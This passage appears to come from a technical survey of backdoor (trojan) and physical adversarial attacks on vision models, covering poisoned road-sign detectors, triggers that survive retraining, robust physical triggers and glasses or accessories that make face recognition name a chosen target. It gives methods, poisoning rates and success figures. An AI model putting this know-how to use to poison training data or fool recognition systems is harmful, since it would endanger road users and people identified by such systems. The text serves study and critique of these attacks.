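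The IARPA programme found a larger version of this problem. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes weaknesses that models often develop without any attacker, by learning false shortcuts from their training data. A model might learn to associate cows with grass, for example. Attackers can potentially exploit these "natural trojans", as the programme called them, in the same way as planted ones. An object that fools a suspect model may therefore fool an untampered one too, and the only way to tell whether it does is to test both.

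### Neurons that respond to the trigger

In the digit networks, some filters in the first layer seemed to respond only to the trigger. Gu and colleagues looked for similar filters in the road-sign networks and found none. They think this is partly because the signs and their triggers appeared at many sizes and angles. Early layers detect simple features such as edges and patches of colour, which later layers combine into shapes. The network may detect the yellow square in the same way, over several layers.

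The trojan was visible in the last convolutional layer. The researchers recorded how strongly each neuron there responded, then averaged these activations separately for clean and triggered images. Three groups of neurons were active when the trigger was present and quiet otherwise, while the trigger left the rest of the layer unchanged. These averages can't establish that the neurons behaved this way on every image, but they do show that the network had neurons that responded specifically to the trigger.

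Neurons that activate on the trigger might not cause the wrong label. Liu and colleagues found better evidence by removing neurons from their rebuilt road-sign detector. They deleted those in the last convolutional layer that responded least to clean images, and stopped once clean accuracy had dropped by about 4 points. The attack's success rate fell from 98% to 35%, so a good part of the trojan depended on neurons that the clean task hardly used.

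Not every trojan has such neurons. The three groups that Gu and colleagues found resulted from how their training happened to turn out. Liu and colleagues later trained a road-sign trojan that confined both normal and triggered behaviour to the same small set, about 3% of the neurons in that layer, and it still succeeded 90% of the time. A trojan doesn't need a separate set of neurons because it can work by suppressing neurons that are normally active or by driving them harder than usual.

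### Retraining on Swedish signs

The group's last experiment concerned a user who downloads the trojaned American detector and adapts it to Swedish signs. The user keeps the convolutional layers, which already extract useful shapes, and trains new fully connected layers on clean Swedish images, with five classes instead of three. The attacker has no part in this retraining. For comparison, the group adapted a clean American network in the same way.

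| Swedish sign class | Effect of the trigger on the honest network's accuracy | Effect of the trigger on the trojaned network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Information | up 2.4 points | down 11.6 points |
| Mandatory | down 4.8 points | down 22.3 points |
| Prohibitory | down 4.3 points | down 8.3 points |
| Warning | down 17.3 points | down 22.6 points |
| Other | down 2.4 points | down 17.2 points |
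| Average | down 2.5 points | down 13.3 points |

On average, the trigger lowered the trojaned network's accuracy from 74.9% to 61.6%, and the honest network's from 72.7% to 70.2%, so roughly 11 points of the drop are due to the trojan. The effect varies a good deal by class. On warning signs, the trojaned network lost 23 points, but the honest network lost 17, so most of the damage there probably came from the square itself.

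The trojan survived because the user kept the layers that contained the trigger neurons. Gu and colleagues checked that the same neurons still responded to the trigger in the Swedish network. Retraining on clean images does little to them, for a reason that Liu and colleagues explain. In ordinary training, the change to the weight between neuron $j$ and a unit $i$ in the next layer is

$$\Delta w_{ij}=-\eta\,\delta_i\,a_j$$

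where $a_j$ is the activation of the neuron, $\delta_i$ measures how the loss changes with the input to unit $i$, and $\eta$ is the step size. If a neuron is silent on every clean image, $a_j$ is always zero and the weight stays as it was. When Liu and colleagues retrained their trojaned American detector on clean images of the same kind of signs, the attack's success rate fell only from 99% to 92%.

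The formula also suggests why the trigger did not push the Swedish network toward any particular wrong label. The network's fully connected layers were new and started from random weights. Training on clean Swedish images changed the weights attached to the trigger neurons little or not at all, so they stayed close to random. When the trigger appeared, these neurons sent a strong signal through those weights, which raised or lowered the five scores more or less arbitrarily. The network mislabeled some signs but labeled most correctly.

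This is a much weaker result than the single-target attack on American signs. The Swedish network still labelled 61.6% of triggered signs correctly, and when it was wrong, the attacker did not control which label it gave. Confusing an information sign with one in the "other" class lowers accuracy as much as missing a prohibition sign, though the consequences on the road would be very different. An attacker who needs a specific wrong label at a specific junction could not rely on this attack.

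Gu and colleagues could make the drop larger by amplifying the trigger neurons before handing over the model. With the signal amplified 20 times, accuracy on triggered signs fell to 45.1%. The 25% drop in the paper's abstract comes from this amplification, though readers could easily attribute it to retraining alone. Amplification also lowered clean accuracy to 68.3%, 4.4 points below the honest network, and did not make the errors targeted.

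The risk of ending up with such a model depends on where people get their models. In the 2019 version, Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then a popular collection of pretrained networks. Of the 27 models with a standard description page, 20 listed no hash, the digital fingerprint that lets a user check a download for tampering. One widely used model listed a hash that didn't match its file, and none of the 25 comments on it mentioned this. Security researcher Hyrum Anderson told SecurityWeek that the attack was certainly possible, but that it was debatable whether it was a real danger. Anderson thought most practitioners either trained their own models or relied on a few large companies.

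Two years later, Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) showed in *Regula Sub-rosa* that a trojan can survive retraining and still be targeted. They started with a network for German signs, which a user then retrained to recognise 17 types of American sign. With the trigger pasted in, the retrained network gave the attacker's chosen label on 100% of test images. Its clean accuracy was 85.6%, against 84.7% for one that started from a network without a trojan. Retraining would have discarded a link between the trigger and a label, so Yao and colleagues instead made the trigger produce the same internal activity as genuine pictures of the target sign, in layers that the user was expected to leave alone. Once the user taught the network to recognise that sign, the network also gave the sign's label to images containing the trigger.

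To do this, the attacker has to guess which sign the user will later add, and needs some pictures of it (50 in this experiment). The attacker also can't use just any yellow square. Yao and colleagues had to compute a trigger pattern to suit the network, much as with an adversarial example. When they tried 100 random patterns instead, the success rate stayed below 20%.

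## Why a trigger learned from edited images can fail in front of a camera

Some trojans work on every edited image but fail on photographs, because a camera rarely reproduces the trigger as it appeared in training. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* with models trained on a trigger whose position and appearance never changed. In the one photograph Gu and colleagues reported, however, a Post-it note activated their trojan, even though the detector had learned the trigger from squares pasted into images.

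### A three-pixel square

The models sorted pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour images, into ten classes. The trigger was a black and grey square, three pixels wide, in the bottom right corner. The longer version of the paper, *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020), reports a poisoning rate of 25%, which is high. With the square in its usual corner, the attack succeeded on 100% of test pictures. Moving the square by two or three pixels reduced the success rate to below 50%.

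A move of that size is less than a tenth of the picture's width, but it is about the width of the trigger, so a square moved three pixels sideways no longer overlaps its old position. The result shows that this trojan depended heavily on location, but it doesn't show that moving a larger trigger by a few pixels would matter.

The group also changed the brightness of the grey pixels while leaving the square in place. Darkening them reduced the success rate sharply, but brightening them made no significant difference. The model may have learned to respond to any strong enough contrast in that corner, since it had evidently not memorised one exact shade.

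Because of this sensitivity, slightly altering every picture before the model classifies it could be a simple defence. Li and colleagues tried mirroring the pictures, and also tried shrinking them by a few pixels and placing them at random positions within a black border. The table gives attack success rates for one of their two network designs.

| Change to the test picture | Square in one corner | Symmetrical trigger | Square, varied during training |
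|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 95.6% | 100% |
| Mirrored | 1.1% | 95.7% | 100% |
| Shrunk by 2 pixels | 22.7% | 67.1% | 100% |
| Shrunk by 4 pixels | 1.6% | 3.7% | 100% |

The symmetrical trigger is a useful check because mirroring doesn't change its appearance or position, and the attack works as well as before. As a defence, shrinking images by 4 pixels lowered clean accuracy from 91.9% to 87.6%, while mirroring lowered it by less than one percentage point.

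For the physical test, the group printed some of the triggered pictures and photographed the prints from near and far. The ordinary trojan failed on all the photographs in the paper, and the model labeled them correctly. A second model, trained on varied triggers, gave the attacker's label, "deer", every time. The longer version of the paper adds photographs of scenes unlike anything in CIFAR-10, with the same outcome.

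The contrast is clear in the paper's example photographs, but the paper gives no count or success rate. The trigger was also part of the print, so the test covers printing, distance and the camera, but not a separate trigger stuck onto an object.

### What the model learns and what the camera changes

If the square occupies the same pixels in every poisoned image, a model that responds only to those pixels can have as low a loss as one that recognises the square anywhere. Li and colleagues shifted the training images at random, which is standard practice, but added the trigger afterwards, so the square always stayed in the same position.

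The group checked this explanation with saliency maps, which show the pixels that most influence the model's output. When the trigger square was in its usual place, the ordinary trojaned model relied mainly on it. After the group mirrored or shrank the image, the model relied on the object's outline instead and labelled the object correctly.

As a camera moves, a trigger's position and size in the image change, just as a stickered sign's do. At twice the distance, the trigger covers about a quarter as many pixels. From an angle, a square trigger looks slanted and uneven. Lighting changes its colours, and poor focus blurs its edges.

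Some of these changes weaken the attack much more than others. In *Trembling triggers*, Pasquini and Böhme (2020) took a published trojaned model that recognises 2,622 faces and altered its square trigger in many ways. Misplacing the trigger or covering part of it weakened the attack most. Shrinking it had a far greater effect than enlarging it, and changing its sharpness had almost none. When the attack failed, the model nearly always gave the person's correct name rather than a third person's.

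The researchers then asked eight volunteers to hold a printed trigger beside their faces in front of a webcam, using positions and sizes also tested digitally. Printed and digital triggers had similar success rates, although the model was generally less confident about the printed ones. Changes too small for people to see never brought the success rate below 50%.

That trojan is much more robust than Li and colleagues', perhaps because its makers used a bigger trigger and computed it to suit the network. The comparison suggests that triggers fail in front of a camera only when the camera alters them beyond what the model learned to accept.

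In *Lilith*, Feng, Su and colleagues (2026) argue that a changed trigger still works if it produces activity inside the network close enough to what the training trigger produced, whether or not the two triggers look alike. In digital tests, they got trojaned models to respond to triggers that had never appeared in training. They also point out that most studies still test only the exact trigger used in training, which reveals little about whether a trojan still works when its trigger changes.

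The same reasoning may explain why the Post-it note worked. Gu and colleagues had pasted their squares onto signs of many sizes and positions, so they had unintentionally trained the detector on a varied trigger.

### Varying the trigger on purpose

Li and colleagues' remedy was to apply a random change $T$ to each poisoned image $x'_j$ during training. In the notation of the earlier sections, the objective becomes:

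$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{loss}\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)\;+\;\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbb{E}_{T}\,\mathrm{loss}\big(f_\theta(T(x'_j)),\,y^*\big)$$

A model that responds to the square in only one place now has a high average loss. When testing this trojan against the mirroring and shrinking defences, the group changed the clean training images in the same way, because otherwise the model might have learned to treat the black border left by shrinking as a trigger.

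Eykholt and colleagues averaged over views in the same way to find their sticker pattern. When training a trojan, the averaging shapes the model's weights instead, so a plain square or an ordinary pair of glasses can work as a trigger from many views.

Variation can make the trojan harder to learn. For one network design, it lowered the symmetrical trigger's success rate on unaltered pictures from 95.6% to 86.0%. Li and colleagues had put this trigger in fewer training images.

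Xue, He and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Backdoor Attacks against Deep Neural Networks in Real Physical World*, measured the benefit with real objects on real faces. Their method, PTB (physical transformations for backdoors), randomly varies the distance, viewing angle, rotation, brightness and noise of the poisoned images in each round of training. They credit the idea to research on robust adversarial examples. Because the changes happen during training, the attacker needs more control than someone who can only add pictures to a dataset.

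The model recognised 100 people with a clean accuracy of 96.3%, and the poisoning rate was 0.5%. Someone then wore the trigger in front of a camera, under either ideal conditions or difficult ones (a "complex scene").

| Trigger | Ideal, ordinary trojan | Ideal, PTB | Complex, ordinary trojan | Complex, PTB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black square on forehead | 91% | 99% | 5% | 78% |
| Black triangle on forehead | 96% | 97% | 11% | 82% |
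| Black-framed glasses | 96% | 100% | 9% | 79% |
| Black square on chin | 87% | 97% | 10% | 75% |

The ordinary trojan did well under ideal conditions, so the camera alone did not make it fail. Adding more poisoned images did not make up for the lack of variety. With 50 poisoned images and a single target person, the success rate in the complex scene was 15% without PTB and 90% with it. The 2022 journal version, *PTB*, repeats the comparison on a second collection of faces, where the success rate in complex conditions was 13% to 21% for the ordinary trojan and 78% to 86% for PTB.

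Each figure in the table averages five training runs, each with a different target person and 20 photographs, so one photograph changes a run's result by 5 points. The gap between the ordinary and PTB runs is far too large for that to matter. For the square on the forehead, the best ordinary run in the complex scene reached 25%, while the worst PTB run reached 65%. Xue and colleagues did not report how an untampered model labelled the same photographs, but with 100 possible names, it would probably rarely output the target's by chance.

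The experiment can't show which condition weakened the attack, because the complex scene combines several difficulties and the paper gives one figure for all of them. PTB's training also used the same kinds of change as the test, so the results provide little evidence about conditions the attacker had not anticipated.

Triggers sometimes carry over to photographs without deliberate variation. Wenger and colleagues found that real accessories could activate trojans trained on digitally inserted ones, and *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) points to a similar result with traffic cones. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026), photographs of real triggers typically caused misclassification at least as often as synthetic ones did. The gap between edited images and photographs should therefore be measured in each case.

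### When looking right is not enough

Some sensors measure properties that a photograph does not capture. A LiDAR scanner, which many self-driving cars use alongside cameras, sends out laser pulses and records a cloud of the points they hit, each with a position and a brightness based on how much light returns. A simulated trigger with the right shape but the wrong brightness may give the model quite different input from the real object.

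Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues tried to close this gap in *MOBA*, a paper for the 2026 AAAI conference, by modelling how the trigger's material reflects laser light. Shiny metal returns a strong signal only when the laser hits it almost straight on. A rough, matt surface scatters light in many directions, so its signal depends less on the angle. They simulated the average brightness of a rough, matt surface across angles. They also gave the simulated trigger fewer points at greater distances, as a real scanner would.

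The detectors were trained on public driving data with only simulated triggers, then tested on about 500 real scans and matching camera images of a car. The car had a flat panel on its rear window that looked to people like a "Baby on Board" sign. The attack shrank the box that the detector drew around the car, or in some tests made it disappear, but did not change the car's label.

The shrinking attack had success rates of 90% to 94% on three LiDAR detectors, compared with 34% to 50% for two earlier methods that the group rebuilt with the same panel. The group defines success here as the proportion by which the boxes shrank, so these figures aren't comparable with the share of photographs that get a chosen label.

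On a detector that combines LiDAR with a camera, results varied greatly with the trigger's material. The matt coating scored 96%, copper 78% and aluminium 37%. Paper versions that people saw as similar scored between 46% and 51%. A trigger can therefore look like its simulated version and still lose about half its effect.

The group also compared ways of simulating brightness. The physical model scored 96%, random brightness values 92%, no brightness values 82%, and one fixed value 80%. Random values did nearly as well as the physical model, which suggests that much of the benefit came from variety in training, as with PTB.

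The extended version, *MOBA* (2025), reports success rates of 100% at close range, 80% at medium range and 100% at long range. Without the adjustment for distance, the rates were 69%, 30% and 69%. The paper doesn't explain the dip at medium range. The method was less reliable at making the car disappear from the combined LiDAR and camera detector, succeeding 58% of the time. None of the tables includes results for an untampered detector, so it is unclear how much a reflective panel alone disturbs the bounding boxes.

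### A trigger that somebody removes

All these tests assume that the trigger is still there when the target arrives. *FRBAT* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, AAAI 2026) points out that a sticker on a road sign stays visible from the moment the attacker puts it up. Someone may notice it and take it down before the attack. A success rate measured with the trigger in place leaves out such failures.

Their alternative is a fluorescent marking that is transparent in ordinary light and glows under an ultraviolet lamp. The model misclassifies the sign only while the lamp is on. In digital tests on three collections of road signs, the average attack success rate was about 97%.

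The physical tests covered distances of 1 to 4 metres and angles of up to 25 degrees to either side. By day, the attack succeeded 90% to 100% of the time at 1 and 2 metres. At 3 and 4 metres, the glow was too faint to see clearly, and the paper marks these positions "N/A" instead of counting them as failures. At night, the attack still worked at 4 metres, but its success rate ranged from 50% to 100% depending on the angle. The paper doesn't give the number of trials, but all the figures are multiples of 10%, which would fit ten trials in each position.

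Wu and colleagues are probably right that a bomb sticker in the middle of a sign would attract attention, but they offer no data on how soon anyone would remove one. Eykholt and colleagues expected people to ignore stickers that looked like graffiti, and the objection hardly applies to glasses that the attacker puts on just before use. The fluorescent version also risks exposure, because somebody has to shine a lamp on the sign at the right moment. The distances are also short. Wang and colleagues' stop-sign tests included distances of 20 to 30 metres.

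### What a sound physical test needs

These experiments differ so much in design that their success rates can't be ranked. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024) reports the same problem with adversarial examples, where differences in light, distance and angle prevent fair comparison. *PADetBench* (2024), a benchmark for physical attacks on object detectors, found that weather, distance and camera angle easily changed the results. Attacks also did worse in its tests than in the papers that introduced them.

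| Test | Conditions varied | Amount of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | None reported | One photograph |
| Li and colleagues | Near and far | Example photographs, number not given |
| Pasquini and Böhme | Position, size, rotation, light | Eight volunteers |
| Xue and colleagues | Several at once | 20 photographs per setting, five training runs |
| Chaturvedi and colleagues | Distance, angle, material | About 500 samples |
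| Wu and colleagues | Distance, angle, day and night | Number of trials not given |

A sound test varies distance, angle and light over the range the real system would meet, and reports a success rate for each combination, because an overall average can hide a distance at which the attack never works. Changing one condition at a time also shows which conditions matter, which testing in a single "complex scene" can't do. Partly for this reason, *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) used life-size cardboard figures in a laboratory with controlled lighting. For video, *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (2026) adds that a test should report whether the error persists from frame to frame.

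The test needs more than one camera because sensors and their software process colour and sharpness differently. It also needs several objects or people, since a trigger may work on one sign or face and not on another. *BadCLIP++* (2026) is a good example of both. Its physical test put printed triggers on more than ten types of object, from fruit to food packaging, and photographed them with two phones without editing the pictures.

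Even a perfect score is weak evidence of a high success rate if there were few trials. If an attack succeeds in all of $n$ independent trials, the data are still compatible, at the usual 5% level, with any true success rate above $0.05^{1/n}$. This bound is 5% for one trial, 74% for ten, 86% for 20 and 97% for 100. Photographs of the same object taken minutes apart are not really independent, so 100 pictures of one sign give much less evidence than 100 pictures of different signs.

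Positions where the camera can't make out the trigger should count as failures if the attack is supposed to work there. The test also needs a clean-model control and pictures without the trigger, because a model can give the attacker's label for other reasons. Pasquini and Böhme's second model, which guessed people's ages, gave that label to more than 40% of faces even after the researchers had removed the trigger completely, because the model was often wrong and nearly all its errors went to that label.

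## Two kinds of glasses that fool face recognition

In two early experiments, a face-recognition model identified people wearing glasses as someone else. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a Crime*, computed a colour pattern for a particular wearer and an untampered model, then printed it on spectacle frames. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, used ordinary glasses, which worked as a physical trigger because the researchers had added wrongly labelled pictures to the training data.

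Both groups used VGG-Face, a published network that recognises 2,622 celebrities. They kept its first 37 layers and trained a new final part to recognise other people. Chen and colleagues also trained a smaller network, DeepID, from scratch, and most of their results come from it.

### A pattern for one face and one model

Sharif and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the model's weights but can't influence its training. They distinguished dodging, where the attacker succeeds if the model gives any wrong name, from impersonation, which is a targeted misclassification.

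The researchers first changed pixels all over the face in the image file. Every attempt succeeded, and the average change to a pixel was only 1.7. But printing and scanning such patterns changed each pixel by 22.9 on average, so changes that small were unlikely to survive.

They therefore limited the change to the frames of a pair of glasses, which covered about 6.5% of the picture but could take on almost any colour. In the notation of the earlier sections, with $\delta$ now confined to the frames, they solved

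$$\min_{\delta}\ \sum_{x\in X}\mathrm{loss}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y^*\big)\;+\;\kappa_1\,\mathrm{TV}(\delta)\;+\;\kappa_2\,\mathrm{NPS}(\delta)$$

$X$ is a set of photographs of the wearer, so the same pattern has to work across small changes in pose. The last term is the printability score that Eykholt and colleagues later borrowed for their stickers. The middle term, total variation, adds up the colour differences between neighbouring pixels:

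$$\mathrm{TV}(\delta)=\sum_{i,j}\sqrt{(\delta_{i,j}-\delta_{i+1,j})^2+(\delta_{i,j}-\delta_{i,j+1})^2}$$

Total variation is higher in speckled patterns than in smooth ones. Cameras tend to lose sharp differences between adjacent pixels, and smooth patterns also look more like real glasses. The constants $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ set the weight of each penalty.

### Six attempts at a chosen name

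Three of the researchers wore the printed frames. One model recognised ten people and the other 143, and both could recognise all three wearers. Each wearer tried to impersonate one randomly chosen person per model. The last column counts only pictures in which the model's confidence in the target exceeded 0.85 for the smaller model or 0.90 for the larger one, since a real system might reject less certain matches.

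| Wearer | People the model knows | Target | Pictures given the target's name | Same, above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | Milla Jovovich | 87.9% | 48.5% |
| B | 10 | Wearer C | 88.0% | 75.0% |
| C | 10 | Clive Owen | 16.1% | 0% |
| A | 143 | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| B | 143 | Colin Powell | 16.2% | 0% |
| C | 143 | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

The average success rate is 68%, or 54% with the threshold, but no single attempt had a rate close to 68%. Four attempts worked on most pictures, and two worked on about one in six. Sharif and colleagues suspect that some targets are harder for some wearers. They point out that one in six might be enough against a system that allows unlimited attempts. With the threshold, however, none of those pictures would have been accepted.

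The conditions were also fairly easy. The wearers stood at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without outside windows, kept a neutral expression and moved their heads only slightly.

Wearer C needed larger frames, covering 10% of the picture, to fool the ten-person model. With the standard frames, C could not dodge recognition in any picture. C was the only person in that model's training pictures who wore glasses, and the researchers think the model had learned to treat glasses as a sign of C. If so, the model had accidentally learned the kind of rule that Chen and colleagues later planted.

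### What ordinary frames do to an untampered model

In the 2016 experiment, both models correctly identified the participants in every picture without glasses, but the researchers did not report results for photographs with ordinary frames. They ran this control digitally in *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2018), adding ordinary-looking glasses to pictures of faces. A ten-person model then misidentified the face as a randomly chosen target 0.79% of the time, and a 143-person model did so less than 0.01% of the time.

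The same glasses made the two models output a wrong name 7.8% and 26.9% of the time, respectively. Ordinary glasses can therefore account for much apparent dodging, but hardly any impersonation.

The 2018 paper retested the 2016 method with three wearers and four models. On average, the models identified the wearers as their targets in only 31% of video frames. The wearers moved their heads more than in the first experiment, and the researchers had added pictures with glasses to the training data. Either change could explain the drop. On the models built from VGG-Face, turning the head 10 degrees away from the camera roughly halved the odds of a successful attack.

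A newer method, which trains a second network to produce patterns that resemble real glasses, averaged about 70%. However, when it failed on a target, the researchers picked another at random. They went through 22 targets to get the 12 results in that average, so the chance of impersonating a person chosen in advance was lower.

### Fifty-seven pictures among 600,000

Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who knows neither the model nor its training data but can add a few labelled pictures to that data, perhaps as an insider on the team that collects it. Their dataset contained around 600,000 images of 1,283 people. In the digital experiment, they pasted a picture of glasses onto the faces of people other than the target and labelled the results with the target's name.

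With 57 such pictures and a medium-sized glasses pattern, the trojan worked on about 90% of test faces with the same glasses pasted on. An attempt counted as a success only if the model named the target with confidence above 0.85, a threshold the group took from Sharif and colleagues. Accuracy on clean images stayed between 97.5% and 98%, compared with 97.83% for an untampered model.

The poisoning rate was about 0.01%, far below the 25% that Li and colleagues used for their corner square. But the dataset averages fewer than 500 images per person, so for a typical target, the poisoned pictures would make up more than a tenth of the images labeled with that person's name. That may help explain why so few were enough.

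The type of glasses mattered more when Chen and colleagues made the pasted glasses faint in the poisoned pictures, so that a person checking the data would be less likely to notice them. With 57 poisoned pictures, the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time using purple sunglasses, but 7% of the time using large black-framed glasses. They suggest that sunglasses are easier to learn because they cover more of the area around the eyes.

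The paper also reports a 100% success rate with only five poisoned pictures, but for a much narrower attack. The trigger was one particular photograph, and the test images were copies of it with a little random noise. This result doesn't show whether a new photograph of the same person would also work.

### Fifty photographs

For the physical test, five friends of the researchers wore two real pairs of glasses, red-framed reading glasses and black sunglasses. The researchers photographed each person in each pair from five angles and did not edit the resulting 50 photographs.

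For each pair of glasses, the researchers tested one person at a time. They put the other four people's 20 photographs in the poisoned data, along with up to 180 digitally edited pictures, and tested the model on that person's five photographs. The model was never trained on that person's face, so it could not have learned to link the face itself to the target's name.

With the sunglasses, two of the five people reached 100% once the training data included 40 poisoned pictures, half of them real photographs. The other three stayed below 100% even with 200. The reading glasses were less effective, although all five people reached at least 20% with 80 poisoned pictures.

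Each of these rates comes from five photographs, so 20% means one photograph worked and 100% means all five did. By the calculation in the previous section, five successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate as low as 55%. The test shows that real glasses can activate the trojan on a new face, sometimes from an extreme angle, but it can't give a reliable success rate for any one person.

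Chen and colleagues found that the attacker had to include real photographs as well as edited pictures, though they don't report how badly edited pictures did alone. Edited pictures were probably not enough because they contained a flat image of the glasses, whereas some of the photographs showed little more than the side of the glasses. The same mismatch between training images and what the camera sees caused Li and colleagues' corner square to fail. When it arises, the attacker needs the actual glasses and several people willing to pose in them before the model is trained.

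The results also depended on the model. With the glasses at full strength in the poisoned pictures, the attack's success rate for one person wearing the reading glasses was only 40% on DeepID after 200 poisoned pictures, but 80% on VGG-Face after 40.

In the VGG-Face model, only the last layer learned from the poisoned data, while the first 37 kept their weights from clean training. Gu and colleagues' Swedish experiment did the reverse, with the trojan in the early layers and clean training at the end. For the trojan to work in VGG-Face, the clean layers must already have responded distinctively to those glasses, and the last layer only had to connect that response to a name. Starting from a clean pretrained network therefore gave little protection against the physical attack.

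### The wrong glasses

If any pair of glasses activated the trojan, ordinary users would set it off by accident, and the owner would soon notice. Chen and colleagues checked for this by giving the trojaned model pictures with different glasses, which they called a wrong key. They counted how often the model misidentified other people as the target.

A different pair of glasses never triggered the backdoor, whether the trigger was sunglasses or reading glasses. The researchers dropped the confidence threshold for this test, so even a low-confidence match would have counted. They report the same 0% success rate for the physical attacks but don't describe which other glasses people wore. The paper shows one wrong pair of each type and doesn't say how many the group tried, so a close copy of the trigger might still work.

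The model probably learned to be this selective from its clean data. A large set of faces is likely to include many people who wear glasses, and a model that labeled them all as the target would misclassify them. Sharif and colleagues' ten-person model was trained on only one person with glasses, which may be why it linked glasses in general to wearer C.

Chen and colleagues don't report testing their sunglasses on a clean model, so they haven't directly ruled out that the sunglasses made untampered models give the target's name too. This seems very unlikely with 1,283 possible names and a threshold of 0.85, especially since ordinary glasses rarely produced a chosen name in Sharif and colleagues' later control.

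### Who can wear them

Sharif and colleagues' attacker needs the model's weights, photographs of the wearer and a custom pair of frames for each combination of wearer, target and model. The group did manage four impersonations without the weights, against a commercial service that returned only its three best guesses and their scores. They tested these glasses only in edited images and did not print them.

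Chen and colleagues' attacker doesn't need the model's weights but has to get pictures into the training set before the model is trained. After that, the same shop-bought glasses can work for other people, though in the test on unseen faces they worked better for some than for others. To impersonate someone else, the attacker has to poison the training data again, while Sharif and colleagues' attacker can compute and print another pair of glasses.

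The two sets of success rates are not directly comparable, partly because Sharif and colleagues' models were trained to recognize the people wearing the glasses. The printed frames had to override a correct name that the model would otherwise give with high confidence. Chen and colleagues' volunteers were not among the people the model was trained to identify, so it had no correct name for them. Sharif and colleagues considered impersonation harder when the model is trained to recognize the impersonator.

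Adversarial glasses can also be shared, at least for dodging recognition. In the 2018 paper, Sharif and colleagues used pictures of 100 people to compute sets of ten universal perturbations, patterns meant to work for many wearers. For more than 90% of the other people the models were trained to recognize, at least one pattern in the set prevented correct recognition. The group tested these patterns only in image files and did not try to make the models output a chosen name. Later researchers have put universal patterns on real objects, including a fabric face mask described in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025). Impersonation can still require a new computation for every wearer, as in the makeup attack described in *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026), which also needs photographs of the wearer and the person being impersonated.

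Shop-bought glasses also have the advantage of looking normal. In an online study, Sharif and colleagues showed 301 people pictures of glasses and asked which designs were real. Participants thought 61% of the real designs were real, compared with 45% of the patterns from the group's newer method and 34% of those from the 2016 method it had used for physical attacks. Participants saw flat pictures rather than glasses on a face, so these figures don't show how many people would notice the printed frames in person.

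Trojan researchers have since considered other things people wear, and *From Detection to Correction* (2025) lists makeup and hats alongside glasses as realistic triggers. Chen and colleagues used only two pairs of glasses and five volunteers, too few to show which accessories make good triggers. Wenger and colleagues studied that question with seven objects.

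## Everyday objects as triggers in face recognition

Sunglasses, a bandana or a few coloured stickers can trigger a trojan in a face-recognition model almost every time, at least when the attacker supplies a large part of the training data. Wenger and colleagues showed this by testing seven objects that anyone can buy. Six worked well as triggers, but the seventh, a pair of clip-on earrings, was much less reliable.

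### Seven objects and ten faces

The other objects were coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, white tape, a bandana and two temporary face tattoos, one an outline and one filled in. Ten volunteers posed for a phone camera indoors and outdoors, with each object and without any. This produced 3,205 photographs, 535 of them without a trigger.

The researchers started with three networks that already recognised faces (VGG16, ResNet50 and DenseNet). They gave each one a new final layer for the ten volunteers and trained only the last two layers. The training data combined correctly labelled photographs with photographs of volunteers wearing one of the objects, which were labelled with the target's name. Each volunteer took a turn as the target. Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate followed by clean accuracy, averaged over all ten targets, at a poisoning rate of 25%.

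| Object | VGG16 | ResNet50 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 100% / 98% | 98% / 90% | 96% / 90% |
| Sunglasses | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 94% / 99% |
| Tattoo, outline | 99% / 99% | 99% / 90% | 95% / 92% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99% / 99% | 99% / 90% | 95% / 93% |
| White tape | 98% / 98% | 95% / 97% | 81% / 94% |
| Bandana | 98% / 100% | 99% / 100% | 98% / 94% |
| Earrings | 69% / 92% | 58% / 89% | 85% / 63% |
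| No trigger | 10% / 100% | 10% / 99% | 10% / 100% |

The objects alone can't explain the high success rates, because the rate on an untampered model would still average 10% over the ten targets, no matter how many errors the sunglasses caused.

The clean accuracy results are less favorable to the attacker than the success rates. On ResNet50, the stickers and both tattoos each lowered clean accuracy by 9 percentage points, and on DenseNet every object except the sunglasses lowered it by at least 6. An owner who knew that these networks could classify 99% or 100% of ordinary photographs correctly would have reason to ask what had gone wrong.

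Most of the test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs, which makes the test easier, so the group also filmed volunteers wearing the bandana in a new setting. According to the paper's supplement, *Supplementary Materials for Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems*, the model identified the person as the target in 95% of the stills. Blurring, compressing or adding noise to test pictures did little to reduce the success rate of the sunglasses and the bandana, the two largest objects. With some of the smaller triggers, the success rate fell as image quality dropped, but so did the model's accuracy.

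### Why the earrings failed

Earrings remained a poor trigger even with more poisoning. At a poisoning rate of 40%, they reached a success rate of 80% on VGG16, but clean accuracy had fallen to 75%. Their small size was probably not the reason, because the tattoos were about as small and worked well.

The researchers suspected that the earrings worked poorly as a trigger because of their position. They used class activation maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that contribute most to the model's answer, and found that the model trained with the earrings relied mainly on facial features, whether or not the person was wearing earrings. They then moved the earrings digitally and trained new models for each position. The attack success rate fell as the earrings moved away from the centre of the face.

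In the most direct test, the researchers compared three objects on and off the face. They edited the earrings onto the middle of the face and moved the sunglasses and bandana down to the neck.

| Object | Network | Success, on face | Success, off face | Clean accuracy, on face | Clean accuracy, off face |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earrings | VGG16 | 99% | 69% | 100% | 91% |
| Bandana | VGG16 | 98% | 72% | 100% | 93% |
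| Sunglasses | VGG16 | 99% | 81% | 100% | 90% |
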